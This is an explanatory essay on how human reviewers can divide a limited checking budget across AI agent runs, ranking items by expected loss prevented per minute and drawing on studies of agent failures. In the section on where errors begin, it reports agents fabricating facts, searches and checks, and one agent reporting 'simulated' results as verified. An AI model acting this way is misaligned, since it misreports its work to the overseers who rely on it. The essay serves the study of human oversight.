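# Where human overseers should spend a limited checking budget on AI agent work

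## What gets checked and why reviewers cannot check it all

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, calling outside software and acting on the results. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, research questions and operate other programs. Agents make mistakes, some of them serious, so people often review their work. Because agents can produce far more than a reviewer has time to read, the reviewer has to choose what to check, and that choice affects which errors get through.

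### What a run contains

A run is the full record of one agent's work on one task, from the instruction to the final output. Engineers also call it a transcript, a trace or a trajectory. Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, says a run includes outputs, tool calls, reasoning, intermediate results and any other interactions. A tool call is an instruction from the agent to outside software, such as a search, a database query or a payment. Logging systems add detail to each step. For example, the system described in OpenAI's *Tracing* stores the step's inputs, outputs, duration and status.

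The amount of material is part of the reviewer's difficulty. According to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an overseer has to follow the agent's reasoning text, the tools it selects, the values it passes to them, its plans, its exchanges with other components and the content it writes. All of this arrives faster than a person can meaningfully review it.

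Reading only the agent's last message is a weak check, though a quicker one. Anthropic's guide describes a flight-booking agent that ends its run by telling the customer that the flight is booked. The customer cares whether a reservation exists in the airline's database, which the message does not prove. Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can reliably catch agents' errors from outputs alone, so someone has to assess the steps while the agent is still working.

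To divide checking time, a reviewer needs units smaller than a run. An item is anything in a run that a person can check by itself, and items come in five kinds:

- Decisions and reasoning. The agent picks a method, leaves out a data source, or concludes that one supplier is cheaper than another. Checking such an item means asking whether it follows from the instruction and the evidence, which takes judgement and usually some knowledge of the field.
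- Identifiers, which point to one particular thing: a citation, an invoice number, a web address, a company's registration number.
- Figures, meaning amounts, dates, percentages and totals. The reviewer can trace a figure to its source or work it out again.
- Code that the agent writes, either as the product itself or as a means of getting the figures.
- Tool arguments, the values that the agent passes in a tool call, such as an account number, a file path or a sum of money.

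Real mistakes fit these kinds fairly well. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of AI models that grade customer-support agents, sorts failures into several types. Two of them involve wrong tool arguments. The agent either passes a tool an argument that appears nowhere in the customer's request or in anything else it has read, or refunds an amount other than the authorised one. Two others are bad decisions, in which the agent issues a refund without confirming that the customer is eligible, or stops before the task is complete. These bad decisions are hard to catch by checking a run item by item, because the error is a missing step. Someone also has to ask what the agent should have done.

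The same value can also count as two items. A supplier's account number is an identifier when it appears in a report and a tool argument when the agent passes it to payment software. An error in the report does no harm until somebody relies on it, but an error in the payment call may send money to a stranger within seconds.

### Error rate, loss, detection rate and cost

The error rate is the share of items of a given kind that are wrong. If a report cites 50 invoice numbers and one belongs to a different supplier, the error rate for identifiers is 2%. Even a low rate makes a mistake likely in a long report. If each of 50 identifiers has a 2% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the report has about a 64% chance of containing at least one mistake. Errors are often not independent, however. Anthropic's guide warns that agents' mistakes can propagate and compound, since each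 step builds on the state left by earlier steps, and one misread column can spoil every total that depends on it.

Loss is the harm an error does if nobody corrects it, measured in money or another common unit. If an agent with authority to refund $40 sends $400 and the customer keeps the money, the loss is $360. Loss also includes the hours people spend on repairs. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026), an account of work on Anthropic's coding agent, makes the point that a software team gains nothing by cutting review time if it then spends the same amount of time fixing what bad code broke.

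A check's detection rate is the chance that it finds an error that is present. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic retrospectively analyzed the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of them before release. These bugs were hard to catch, since all of them had slipped past whatever checks were in place at the time, so the detection rate on ordinary bugs could well be higher.

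The checking budget is the reviewer's time, in minutes. Comparing one total with one invoice might take a minute, but checking a long coding run takes much longer. *AgentLens*, a 2026 study of how to grade coding agents, reports that its annotators read a lengthy record and apply a rubric of several pages, and it calls this work exhausting and error-prone. A slow check can therefore also miss many errors.

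### Output grows faster than reading time

Anthropic's codebase shows how quickly the volume can rise. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an average of about 2,500 changes a day were merged, or added to the shared code, in May 2026, and over 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure looks more like a peak than a monthly average, because Willison (2026), a software developer who republished the company's chart in a blog post of the same title, describes about 17,000 changes a day in early September, nearly seven times the May average, and a high of 30,401 on 9 September.

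If reviewers spent one minute on each change, barely enough to read its description, May's volume would take about 42 hours a day, or the full working day of five people. The September peak would take about 507 hours a day, or more than sixty people working full-time.

Anthropic says the bottleneck is source control, builds and the automated tests that run on each change, rather than human review. One likely reason is that people no longer read most of the code closely. Wang's team, which keeps its code in a separate repository, calls manual line-by-line review at this pace "incredibly difficult if not impossible" and has moved most of the reading to machines. It wants most pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. From June to September, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that engineers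 had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is encouraging, though engineers revert a change only when somebody notices a problem, and the team is describing its own product.

Few organisations merge code at Anthropic's rate, but the imbalance does not depend on size. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity does not grow just because agents can produce more patches. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) treats overseers' attention as a shared and scarce resource. It models several agents that all want answers from one person, who can handle at most one question per period, and recommends counting the attention each question uses against asking it. The same reasoning applies to checks. Checking a harmless footnote leaves less time to check a payment instruction, and fatigue further reduces the time in which a reviewer can check well.

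### Three reasons to check an item

A reviewer may check an item to catch an error before it does harm, to estimate how many errors there are, or to learn what to fix in the agent. The items worth checking depend on the reviewer's purpose.

When the goal is to catch errors, the best items to check are those that are likely to be wrong, would do a lot of damage if they were, and take little time to check. Checks on items chosen for their risk or importance are called targeted checks. A reviewer needs to check a payment before the agent sends it, but can leave a paragraph until the report is about to go out. Targeted checks cannot, however, give a reliable count of all the errors. If a reviewer picks the 20 oddest-looking figures out of 200 and finds five wrong, the 25% error rate applies only to the odd-looking figures, and the other 180 might contain no errors or a dozen.

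Estimation requires random checks, in which each item has a known probability of being selected. Most of the selected items will usually be correct and many will be trivial, so the checks look like a waste of time to someone who wants to catch errors. Tax authorities have faced this tension for decades. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a study conducted with the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), names two of the agency's most important auditing objectives as identifying suspected misreporting and estimating the "tax gap" between what people owe and what they pay. Auditing only the most suspicious returns helps the IRS find misreporting but distorts its estimate of the tax gap.

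Checking a random sample can still undercount errors, because examiners miss some of them. According to the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the IRS adjusts its audit results for misreporting that its examiners failed to detect. The adjustment raises the estimate of tax that individuals underreport from $145 billion to $278 billion a year for 2014–2016. If the correction is right, trained examiners found about 52% of the underreported tax in the returns they audited. Similarly, a reviewer who finds three errors in a random sample of an agent's work needs some idea of the detection rate to estimate how many more the sample contains.

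Reviewers who want to learn what to fix need another way of choosing what to check. They need to know why the agent went wrong, which a single figure seldom shows, so it makes sense to read a whole run or a long stretch of one. A varied set of runs is more useful than a large one, because the tenth example of a familiar fault teaches little. *CAVEAT* (2026), a study of agents that shop on a user's behalf, drew 200 runs at random. One researcher began by reading a subset with no fixed scheme, noting where the agent departed from what the user had asked for. The coding scheme for the review covers, among other things, whether the agent missed, misread or forgot a fact that mattered to its choice. The researchers used the review to generate hypotheses, which they tested with separate controlled analyses, and not to estimate how common each fault was.

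Once a team has named the faults, it can count them across many runs. OpenAI's *Trace grading* documentation recommends labelling the steps of a run so that developers can see where the agent erred and improve that part. In *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026), an AI model writes a report on each run that lists the suspected failure steps, their categories and a root cause. Developers can then pool the categories to find recurring faults.

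Sometimes the check itself is faulty. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published computational results. A researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after the faults were fixed and the model was given a less restrictive set-up. A reviewer who only wanted to know which answers had failed would have had no reason to examine the test itself.

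One check can serve more than one purpose, so the purposes need not have wholly separate budgets. Bennett's *Preliminary Results of the National Research Program's Reporting Compliance Study* explains that the IRS used its survey of 1988 tax returns both to measure reporting accuracy nationally and to update the formulas that select returns for audit. *Closing the gap* (2007), from the W. P. Carey School of Business, says the real value of random audits is that they show whom to target next. The 2022 study with the IRS proposes a selection method that gives an unbiased estimate while bringing in about as much revenue as the baseline methods. But a reviewer who never selects at random gets no unbiased estimate, however many errors the targeted checks find.

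### A supplier-cost report

Suppose a company asks an agent to report on its supplier costs. The report contains 120 identifiers, such as invoice and contract numbers, and 200 figures, which come from a 600-line script the agent wrote to process the data. The agent also made six key decisions, such as which costs to include and how to treat discounts, and three tool calls that change outside systems. One reviewer has 120 minutes to check the work, but the identifiers and figures alone would take 160 minutes at thirty seconds each. A reviewer who wants to catch errors might start with a tool call that alters a payment record. To estimate the error rate among the figures, the reviewer would check a random sample of them, even though most will be uninteresting. To find out why the agent misreads discounts, the reviewer would start with a figure known to be wrong and trace it back through the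 run to the step that introduced the error.

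## Dividing the budget: loss prevented per minute of checking

The reviewer of the supplier-cost report has 120 minutes and more than 300 items to choose from. Some are quite likely to be wrong but would do little harm, while others are probably right but would be very expensive if wrong. To compare a payment instruction with a page of invoice numbers, the reviewer needs a single measure. The simplest is the loss a check is expected to prevent, divided by the minutes it takes.

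### The rule

Without a check, an item's expected loss is p × L, where p is its error rate and L is the loss in dollars if it is wrong. A check with detection rate d reduces the expected loss to p × L × (1 − d), because an error survives only if the reviewer misses it. The check therefore prevents an average loss of p × L × d. If it takes c minutes, it prevents p × L × d / c dollars of loss per minute. The rule is to rank items by this ratio and check them in that order until time runs out.

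Dividing the loss prevented by time matters because one valuable check can use up the time for several smaller ones that together prevent more. For example, six three-minute checks that each prevent $80 in losses prevent $480 in total, while a single 20-minute check that prevents $300 would take slightly longer than all six.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula to decide which of a language model's answers a person should review first. It multiplies the risk that an answer is wrong by its impact and its "affordance", meaning how easily someone could correct it from the available evidence, then divides by the effort of reviewing it. The formula was tested on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. With enough capacity to review 20% of the answers, ranking by risk alone and ranking by the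 full formula selected almost the same number of wrong answers. But the evidence was good enough to correct about 102 of the wrong answers selected by the full formula, compared with about 43 of those selected by risk alone.

This suggests that d should be the chance that a check leads to a correction, since finding an error that nobody can fix prevents no loss unless somebody withdraws the work. But the better queue left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because severe errors in this benchmark were harder to correct. The main test assumed every answer took the same time to review, so it is evidence for the formula's numerator but provides little evidence about dividing by time.

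The ranking doesn't show where to stop checking. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a stopping point for values that software reads from invoices and bank statements. A value is worth reviewing if the expected loss from accepting it is greater than the cost of the review plus the expected loss from errors that remain afterward. In the notation used here, pLd has to exceed the cost of the reviewer's time. If that time costs $1 a minute, an item is not worth checking for errors when doing so prevents less than $1 of expected loss per minute, even if the reviewer has time to spare.

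### The supplier-cost report with numbers

The numbers in the table below are invented. The times allow for tracing a detail to its source, which takes longer than a thirty-second look. "Calculation path" means the part of the script that produces the headline figures.

| Items | p | L | d | c (minutes) | Prevented per check | Prevented per minute | Minutes for the group | Prevented by the group |
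|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tool calls that change outside systems | 0.04 | $10,000 | 0.7 | 4 | $280 | $70.00 | 12 | $840 |
| 6 decisions | 0.15 | $4,000 | 0.6 | 8 | $360 | $45.00 | 48 | $2,160 |
| 10 headline figures | 0.05 | $2,000 | 0.8 | 3 | $80 | $26.67 | 30 | $800 |
| Code on the calculation path | 0.20 | $3,000 | 0.5 | 20 | $300 | $15.00 | 20 | $300 |
| 120 identifiers | 0.02 | $100 | 0.9 | 2 | $1.80 | $0.90 | 240 | $216 |
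| 190 other figures | 0.05 | $50 | 0.8 | 3 | $2.00 | $0.67 | 570 | $380 |
| Remaining code | 0.20 | $300 | 0.4 | 90 | $24 | $0.27 | 90 | $24 |

Checking everything would take 1,010 minutes and prevent $4,720 in losses. Checking only the first four groups would take 110 minutes and prevent $4,100, or 87% of that total in 11% of the time. Spreading the 120 minutes evenly would cover about 12% of every group and prevent about $560.

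The reviewer has ten minutes left. Checking five more identifiers in that time would prevent $9 of loss, so the reviewer gives up very little by doing random checks instead.

Ranking by error rate alone would put code first, so the reviewer would spend 110 minutes reading all of it, have time for one decision, and prevent only $684 in losses. Ranking by loss alone selects the same four groups as the full formula in this case. The losses in the table differ by a factor of 200 and the error rates by only a factor of ten, so the losses affect the ranking more. A reviewer who didn't know the error rates could still do well by estimating what each mistake would cost.

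There is some experimental evidence that moving a check, without increasing the budget, can make a large difference, though the checkers were AI models, not people. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol six inherited notes about a business and let them look up the source records behind two. One note ruled out a discount, but a newer record had withdrawn that restriction. The models looked up the newer record only about one time in five, and in the first run 34 of 150 decisions agreed with it. When Nakayashiki moved one of the two look-ups to that record, 145 of 150 decisions agreed with it. Across the repeat experiments, the gain was 61 to 89 percentage points.

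The experimenter knew which record mattered, but a real reviewer would not. In a further experiment, though, Nakayashiki only told the models to prefer notes that state a limit on an action under consideration. This one-sentence instruction produced a gain of 89 points, so a rough idea of which records matter may be enough.

### When working down the list is optimal

If the reviewer can split checks freely, and half a check prevents half the loss, the ranking gives the best plan. Any other plan spends time on a lower-ranked item while a higher-ranked one still needs checking, and moving a minute to the higher-ranked item prevents more loss. The ranking is also optimal if the budget runs out exactly at the end of a check.

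Most checks cannot be divided in this way. Reading half of a calculation may reveal nothing about whether the result is right. Choosing among indivisible items with a limited budget is called the knapsack problem. Starting with the checks that prevent the most loss per minute can miss the set that prevents the most loss within the budget.

Suppose the reviewer has 107 minutes instead of 120. Checking the tool calls, decisions and headline figures takes 90 minutes, which leaves 17, but the code on the calculation path needs 20. If the reviewer skips the code and checks eight identifiers, the plan prevents about $3,814 in losses. If the reviewer instead drops one headline figure, that frees three minutes, so the code fits and the plan prevents $4,020.

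If the checks do not overlap in what they prevent, following the ranking falls short of the best plan by at most the value of the first check that does not fit, which here is $300. That is small because no single check takes up most of the budget. With ten minutes to divide between a nine-minute check worth $900 and a two-minute check worth $210, the ranking picks the shorter check, which leaves too little time for the longer one and prevents $210 of loss instead of $900. It is sensible to follow the ranking and then try a swap or two among the last few checks near the cut-off. If the checks take whole numbers of minutes, a short program can find the best set exactly, but the guesses behind the ranking are rarely good enough to justify one.

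### How long to spend on each item

The table gives each check a fixed length, but a reviewer can spend five minutes or half an hour on a decision, and usually finds less in the later minutes. The mathematics for dividing that time comes from Bernard Koopman's work for the US Navy on how to divide a limited search for an object at sea, such as a submarine. He wrote up the results in 1946 and published a reworked version in the open literature as *The Theory of Search* (Koopman, 1957).

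Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, derives the detection curve in a few steps. The searcher's path consists of many short, independent segments, and each has a small chance of passing close enough to the target. The search fails only if every segment misses. The chance of failure therefore shrinks exponentially with the length of the path, and some of the effort always goes over ground that the searcher has already covered. For a reviewer, the corresponding detection rate after t minutes is

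1 − e^(−kt)

where k measures how quickly the reviewer finds errors of that kind. With k = 0.1, the detection rate is 39% after five minutes, 63% after ten and 86% after twenty.

The next minute on an item then prevents about k × pL × e^(−kt) dollars of loss, which falls as t grows. If that amount is higher for one item than for another, the reviewer should move a minute from the second item to the first. The best split is therefore the one where the last minute on each item prevents the same loss.

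Take two decisions with expected losses (pL) of $600 and $150, k = 0.1 for both, and 30 minutes to divide. The condition is

600 × e^(−0.1 t₁) = 150 × e^(−0.1 t₂)

Taking logarithms gives t₁ − t₂ = ln(4)/0.1, or about 13.9 minutes. Since the two times add up to 30 minutes, the larger decision gets 21.9 and the smaller one 8.1. This split prevents about $616 in losses, compared with $583 for an equal split and $570 for spending all 30 minutes on the larger decision. These gains are modest next to the difference between $560 and $4,100 in the main example, so choosing the right items matters much more than timing each check precisely.

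By the same equation, the smaller decision should get no time if the total budget is less than 13.9 minutes. Engler shows that this extends to any number of search areas, with areas below the threshold getting no effort. After the 30 minutes above, another minute on either decision would still prevent about $6.70 in losses. Checking an identifier from the table, where two minutes give a 90% detection rate, initially prevents only about $2.30 a minute, so the reviewer should not check it.

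Koopman also found that getting extra time does not change how the earlier time should have been divided. If the reviewer has found nothing after 30 minutes and gets ten more, five should go to each decision, which gives the same totals as planning for 40 minutes from the start. This is exact for a search for one target and close to right for separate errors that are rare. A reviewer who is unsure how much time there will be can therefore start with the best items and do more checking later.

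Whether real detection follows this curve depends on the task. In *Effects of magnification modes and location cues on visual inspection performance*, a 2019 experiment in which 28 people searched images for targets, the search times fitted an exponential curve well (R² = 0.946). The fitted line implies a delay of nearly a minute before the first detections, after which the share of targets not yet found halves about every two minutes. But searching an image is much simpler than judging an argument. In *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, de Guenin (1961) warned that the exponential assumption has drawbacks outside some military uses and gave a general method for other curves.

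Long scripts are an exception. A reviewer may need ten minutes to understand the code before they have any chance of spotting a mistake, so a five-minute check would be wasted. It is better to give such a check enough time or skip it.

Diminishing returns can also make a second look at one item more valuable per minute than a first look at another. After the first 110 minutes in the example, about $2,300 of expected loss remains in items the reviewer has already checked, and only $775 in items nobody has opened. An independent second look at a decision would prevent $144 of expected loss in eight minutes, or $18 a minute, which is more than the first look at the code. The second look is worth that much only if it comes from another reviewer or uses another method, such as redoing the comparison from the raw invoices, because when the same person rereads the same argument, whatever made the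 error convincing the first time is still there.

Fatigue from checking one item carries over to the next. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a person who approves or rejects a coding agent's actions and tires a little with each request. In the model, sending the person more actions can make the system less safe, because routine requests use up attention needed for dangerous ones. This result comes from a model, not a study of people, but the effect could be considerable. If reading identifiers first lowered the detection rate on the six decisions from 0.6 to 0.5, the reviewer would prevent $360 less in losses on those decisions, which is more than checking all 120 identifiers would prevent. It therefore makes sense to do the most valuable checks first, while the reviewer is fresh.

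### Errors that depend on one another

So far each item has been treated separately, but errors in a run often spread to later steps. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 74 of them, the agents kept and reused the faulty information, and the median error passed through five recorded steps between its origin and the visible symptom. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot show how often errors spread in ordinary work.

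The loss assigned to an upstream error should therefore include the loss from everything built on it. If a misread discount column leads the company to renew the wrong contract, the cost of that contract counts as a loss from the line of code that misread the column. The reviewer then has to avoid counting the same loss again for each downstream figure. In the table, p for a headline figure covers only mistakes that arise at the figure itself, such as a number copied from the wrong row. If the reviewer also counted every figure that a faulty script might spoil, p would rise from 0.05 to 0.24. Checking headline figures would then seem to prevent $128 of loss a minute and would rank above checking the tool calls, although the total harm at stake had not changed.

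Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, make a similar separation for groups of cooperating AI models. They measure how much each agent's performance has declined, subtract the part explained by declines in the agents that feed into it, and treat the rest as the agent's own fault. They then give extra evidence to the agent with the largest remainder. In tests with three Qwen models, this raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over supplying no evidence, with 16% more text to process. That comparison does not show how much of the gain came from choosing the right agent. But a reviewer can usefully apply the same idea by estimating how likely each item is to be wrong if everything it relies on is right.

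Dependence can also make a check far more valuable, because finding one systematic error may let overseers correct many items. The table treats the 120 identifiers as separate, each with a 2% chance of being wrong. Suppose instead that they all come from one supplier file, with a 2% chance that the agent used the wrong file and so got all 120 wrong. The average error rate is the same, but the first two-minute check now prevents an expected loss of 0.02 × $12,000 × 0.9, or $216. That is $108 a minute instead of $0.90, and better than anything in the table. A second check on the same file is worth only a tenth as much, and a third is worth almost nothing.

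The reviewer should check one item from each shared source before taking a second from any of them, and recalculate the ranking after each choice. Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026), in *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β*, prove a worst-case guarantee for this approach when each addition is worth less as the chosen set grows. The method repeatedly takes the item that adds the most value per unit of budget, then compares the resulting set with the best single item. The better of the two always achieves at least 42.9% of the best possible value.

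They advise skipping an item that does not fit and continuing down the list, since stopping there lowers the guarantee to 35.8%. The guarantee improves when each check takes a small part of the budget. If no check takes more than a sixth of the time, as with 20 minutes out of 120, the ranking alone guarantees about 57%. These percentages are minimums, set by specially constructed bad cases, and ordinary lists should do much better. They do not apply when one check is worth little without another. For instance, comparing a figure with a spreadsheet proves little until somebody has checked the spreadsheet.

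A run can also contain more than one error, so finding one is no reason to stop checking. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, causally independent fault in 34 of the 95 failed runs, and in those runs correcting only the first would not have been enough.

Dependence also affects the order of work. The ranking puts headline figures above the code, but if the reviewer checks ten figures and then finds a bug in the script, the figures change and the 30 minutes spent on them may be wasted. With the table's numbers, the code check has a 10% chance of finding a mistake, and the checks on the six decisions have a 43% chance of finding at least one. Once the reviewer has chosen items by rank, it is better to check the decisions first, then the code, then the figures. If the agent has not yet carried out the tool calls, they come before all of these.

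### When the guesses are wrong

The rule's weak point is that p and L are usually guesses. Errors in c and d are less of a problem. A reviewer can estimate c by timing a few checks, and d cannot exceed 1, so a guess of 0.4 or more is too low by at most a factor of 2.5. But a guess at the loss from a bad decision could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Because the formula multiplies p and L, a tenfold error in either one changes the result tenfold.

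| Items | As guessed, per minute | Ten times lower | Ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | $70.00 | $7.00 | $700 |
| Decisions | $45.00 | $4.50 | $450 |
| Headline figures | $26.67 | $2.67 | $267 |
| Code on the calculation path | $15.00 | $1.50 | $150 |
| Identifiers | $0.90 | $0.09 | $9.00 |
| Other figures | $0.67 | $0.07 | $6.67 |
| Remaining code | $0.27 | $0.03 | $2.67 |

For decisions and code, only a higher loss can produce the values in the last column, because multiplying their error rates by ten would give probabilities above 1.

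A single tenfold error in any estimate would leave the same four groups ranked above the other three, so the 120-minute plan would not change. If the reviewer has overestimated the value of checking the code on the calculation path tenfold, checking it still prevents $1.50 of loss a minute, compared with $0.90 for identifiers. If the reviewer has underestimated the value of checking identifiers tenfold, their figure rises to $9 a minute, which is still below the $15 estimated for the code.

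The order within the top four can change. Any of the first three groups can fall to fourth place after one tenfold reduction, and the code can rise from fourth to first. Good guesses therefore matter more when time is short. A reviewer with 120 minutes checks all four groups anyway, but one with 60 minutes who follows the ranking would spend the whole hour on the tool calls and decisions, expecting to prevent $3,000 in losses. If the true loss from a bad decision were $400 instead of $4,000, that hour would prevent only $1,056, while checking the tool calls, the code and nine headline figures would have prevented $1,860 in 59 minutes.

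Even the main division can be wrong if the reviewer makes two mistakes in opposite directions. If identifiers are worth ten times what the reviewer thinks and tool calls a tenth, identifiers come out ahead, at $9 against $7. Park and colleagues found a similar pattern when they randomly changed the scores for how easily a reviewer can correct each type of error. When the scores, which run from 0 to 1, shifted by up to 0.1, their ranking beat the risk-only queue in all 1,000 trials. It won in 94.3% of trials with shifts of up to 0.2 and 84.3% with shifts of up to 0.3.

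Because the gaps in the table are so wide, the reviewer does not need precise estimates. The reviewer can usually sort losses into rough classes, such as $100, $1,000 and $10,000, and think harder only about items near the point where time runs out. For example, the reviewer does not need to know whether a payment error would cost $8,000 or $12,000 if the payment would be checked either way.

Group averages can cause bigger mistakes than rough guesses do. The 120 identifiers have an average loss of $100, but one of them might be the account number for the company's next payment. If an error in that number would cost $10,000, checking it prevents $90 of loss per minute, which puts it at the top of the list. Before setting a whole group aside, the reviewer should spend a minute looking for the few items in it that somebody is about to act on.

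## Plans, reasoning and conclusions: where errors enter an agent's run

The 15% rate of wrong decisions in the supplier-cost table was invented, but several research teams have read agents' runs from beginning to end and marked the errors. Their results suggest that a reviewer should concentrate on commitments, which are claims and choices that the agent treats as settled for the rest of the run. A commitment often rests on a much earlier assumption, so the timing of the review also matters.

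### Errors cluster where the agent commits itself

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,790 runs by deep-research agents, which answer hard questions by searching the web, reading sources and combining what they find. The team ran GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 465 tasks in each of two agent frameworks (the software that gives a model its tools and keeps it working). These models date from 2025, so current ones would probably make fewer mistakes on the same tasks. The team turned 1,000 of the runs into a benchmark, TELBench, but the figures below cover all 2,790.

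The team divided each run into spans, or stretches of work with one immediate aim, such as finding a source or comparing two candidates. Two AI models from different families proposed spans that might contain errors. Two human experts then read each run in full, checked each proposal against the evidence and added errors the models had missed. Seven experts shared this work, and each spent more than 300 hours on it. They marked a span as an error if it introduced, relied on or finalized a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affected the answer. They did not count failed searches, tentative guesses or mistakes the agent later corrected.

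Retrieval spans, in which the agent searches or opens sources, were the most numerous, but the experts marked only 2.9% of them as errors. A reviewer who opened these spans at random would read about 34 on average to find one error. The experts marked 60.5% of decision spans, in which the agent compares candidates or settles on one, and 51.8% of finalization spans, in which it writes the answer.

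Part of this gap comes from the definition of an error. A search that leads nowhere is harmless under these rules, whereas a decision commits the agent to something and so is far more likely to count as an error. This matters little to a reviewer, who wants to skip harmless searches anyway. But 60.5% would be a poor value of p for ordinary work, because the tasks came from benchmarks designed to be hard. The comparison between stages is more useful than the rates themselves. In the supplier-cost report, it supports checking the six decisions before reading the log of files the agent opened.

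The experts marked at least one error in 97.3% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer and in 36.9% of the successful runs. Since 67.7% of all runs contained a marked error, these figures imply that about half the runs failed, and that the failure rate was about 73% for runs with a marked error and about 4% for runs without one. Marked errors therefore predict wrong answers well. However, the experts could see the correct answer, which a working reviewer can't, and this made it much easier to find where a run went wrong.

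### The commonest fault is not the most harmful

Wang, Feng and colleagues also sorted the errors into 18 kinds. Gaps in the evidence were the most common, but runs with such gaps failed less often than runs with certain rarer errors. These included skipping a check on one of the task's conditions, misunderstanding a condition, searching among the wrong candidates and clinging to an early candidate.

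This is probably because an unsupported claim can still be true. In one run, the agent had to find an essay by a historian who had later given seven invited talks on the Siege of Leningrad. A helper agent reported that Alexis Peri had given seven, although the run shows no searches by the helper that could have established this. The main agent repeated the claim as if someone had verified it, and then gave the essay's correct title.

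An agent can exclude the right answer by mistake when it decides which candidates to consider. In another task, the agent had to find which fruits in a Janet Fish painting had also appeared on an ocean liner's 1949 breakfast menu. It found a partial description of the painting and treated watermelon, pears and lemons as the complete list. The correct answer was pears and bananas. The agent later ran searches about pears and bananas, but it concluded that the painting contained no bananas and that the question was mistaken.

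The frequency of a fault gives the reviewer p, as defined in the previous section, but not L. A reviewer who looks first for missing sources will find many errors, but quite a few of them will not have changed the answer. It is often better to check first whether the agent applied every condition in the instruction to the right thing. This order is less suitable when a client will rely on the evidence itself, as with the citations in a legal brief, because an unsupported claim is then a loss even if it is true.

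### Most failures in two studies began early

The 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied also show where errors begin. Most are attempts by teams of agents to answer research questions, and 88 come from a public collection called Who&When. Claude, which annotated the runs, looked for the earliest error that led to each failure. In the Who&When runs, this error occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run.

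Wrong decisions, in which the agent had adequate information and still chose badly, accounted for 42% of the origins. Another 26% were fabrications, in which an agent reported a fact or search result it had never obtained or a check it had never run. Misread or dropped observations made up 11%. Most of the rest were faulty handovers between agents, tool problems or defective instructions.

The record of a run often contained the evidence a reviewer would have needed to catch the error. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence in the record contradicted the error before the failure became visible, and in 32 of those it was already there when the agent made the error. Agents acted on such evidence in only seven runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported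 the gyms as verified.

Noticing a problem also doesn't mean an agent has fixed it. An agent, tool or verifier flagged something in 29 runs, but none of the responses fully removed the error. Typically the agent made a new plan that changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the error. A reviewer who reads "I noticed an issue and revised my approach" should therefore check whether the agent still holds the faulty belief.

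Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, found a similar pattern in coding agents. They studied 1,794 runs on 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents work through a command line. The runs covered seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in three agent frameworks. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people reviewed each failed run and decided the final labels.

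The 1,184 failed runs had a median length of 27 steps, and the median position of the decisive error, the one that determined the failure, was step 7. By about step 12, half the runs had passed the point after which the agent never recovered. The median gap between the decisive error and that point was one step, although in 239 runs it was more than ten. The first visible sign of trouble came at around step 16.

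In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong folder. No error message appeared until step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the project and learned that it was not in the project's folder.

False premises, meaning unverified assumptions about the task or the environment, caused 30.7% of the decisive errors, more than any other fault. Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement caused 14.9%. Zhao and colleagues traced 57.9% of decisive errors to information that the agent had available but misused or failed to check, and 32.8% to a lack of knowledge or skill. Errors of the first kind were the largest group in all 21 combinations of model and framework, with shares between 44% and 80%, so this pattern is more likely than any particular error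 rate to hold for newer models.

### Which controls would have reached the errors

Wang, Wen and colleagues also had the annotating model judge which controls would have observed each error and been able to act on it. Several controls could apply to the same run, but the model chose only one as the most direct.

| Control | What it does | Runs it would have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
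|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | Reads outputs and evidence, including evidence the agent did not use | 70 (74%) | 11 |
| Task contract | Fixes the goal, limits and required evidence before work starts | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Environment check | Compares a belief with the actual state of files or systems | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Stall rule | Stops or escalates a run that is getting nowhere | 38 (40%) | 14 |
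| Source records | Attach a source to every stored fact | 36 (38%) | 20 |
| Human review | Lets a person veto or escalate after seeing effects and evidence | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Runtime policy | Blocks actions that break a written rule | 30 (32%) | 3 |
| Tests | Compare the product with a stated requirement | 20 (21%) | 8 |
| Coordination protocol | Governs messages and handovers between agents | 18 (19%) | 4 |
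| Information-flow separation | Prevents retrieved text from triggering actions | 4 (4%) | 1 |
| Checkpoint | Restores an earlier saved state | 1 (1%) | 0 |

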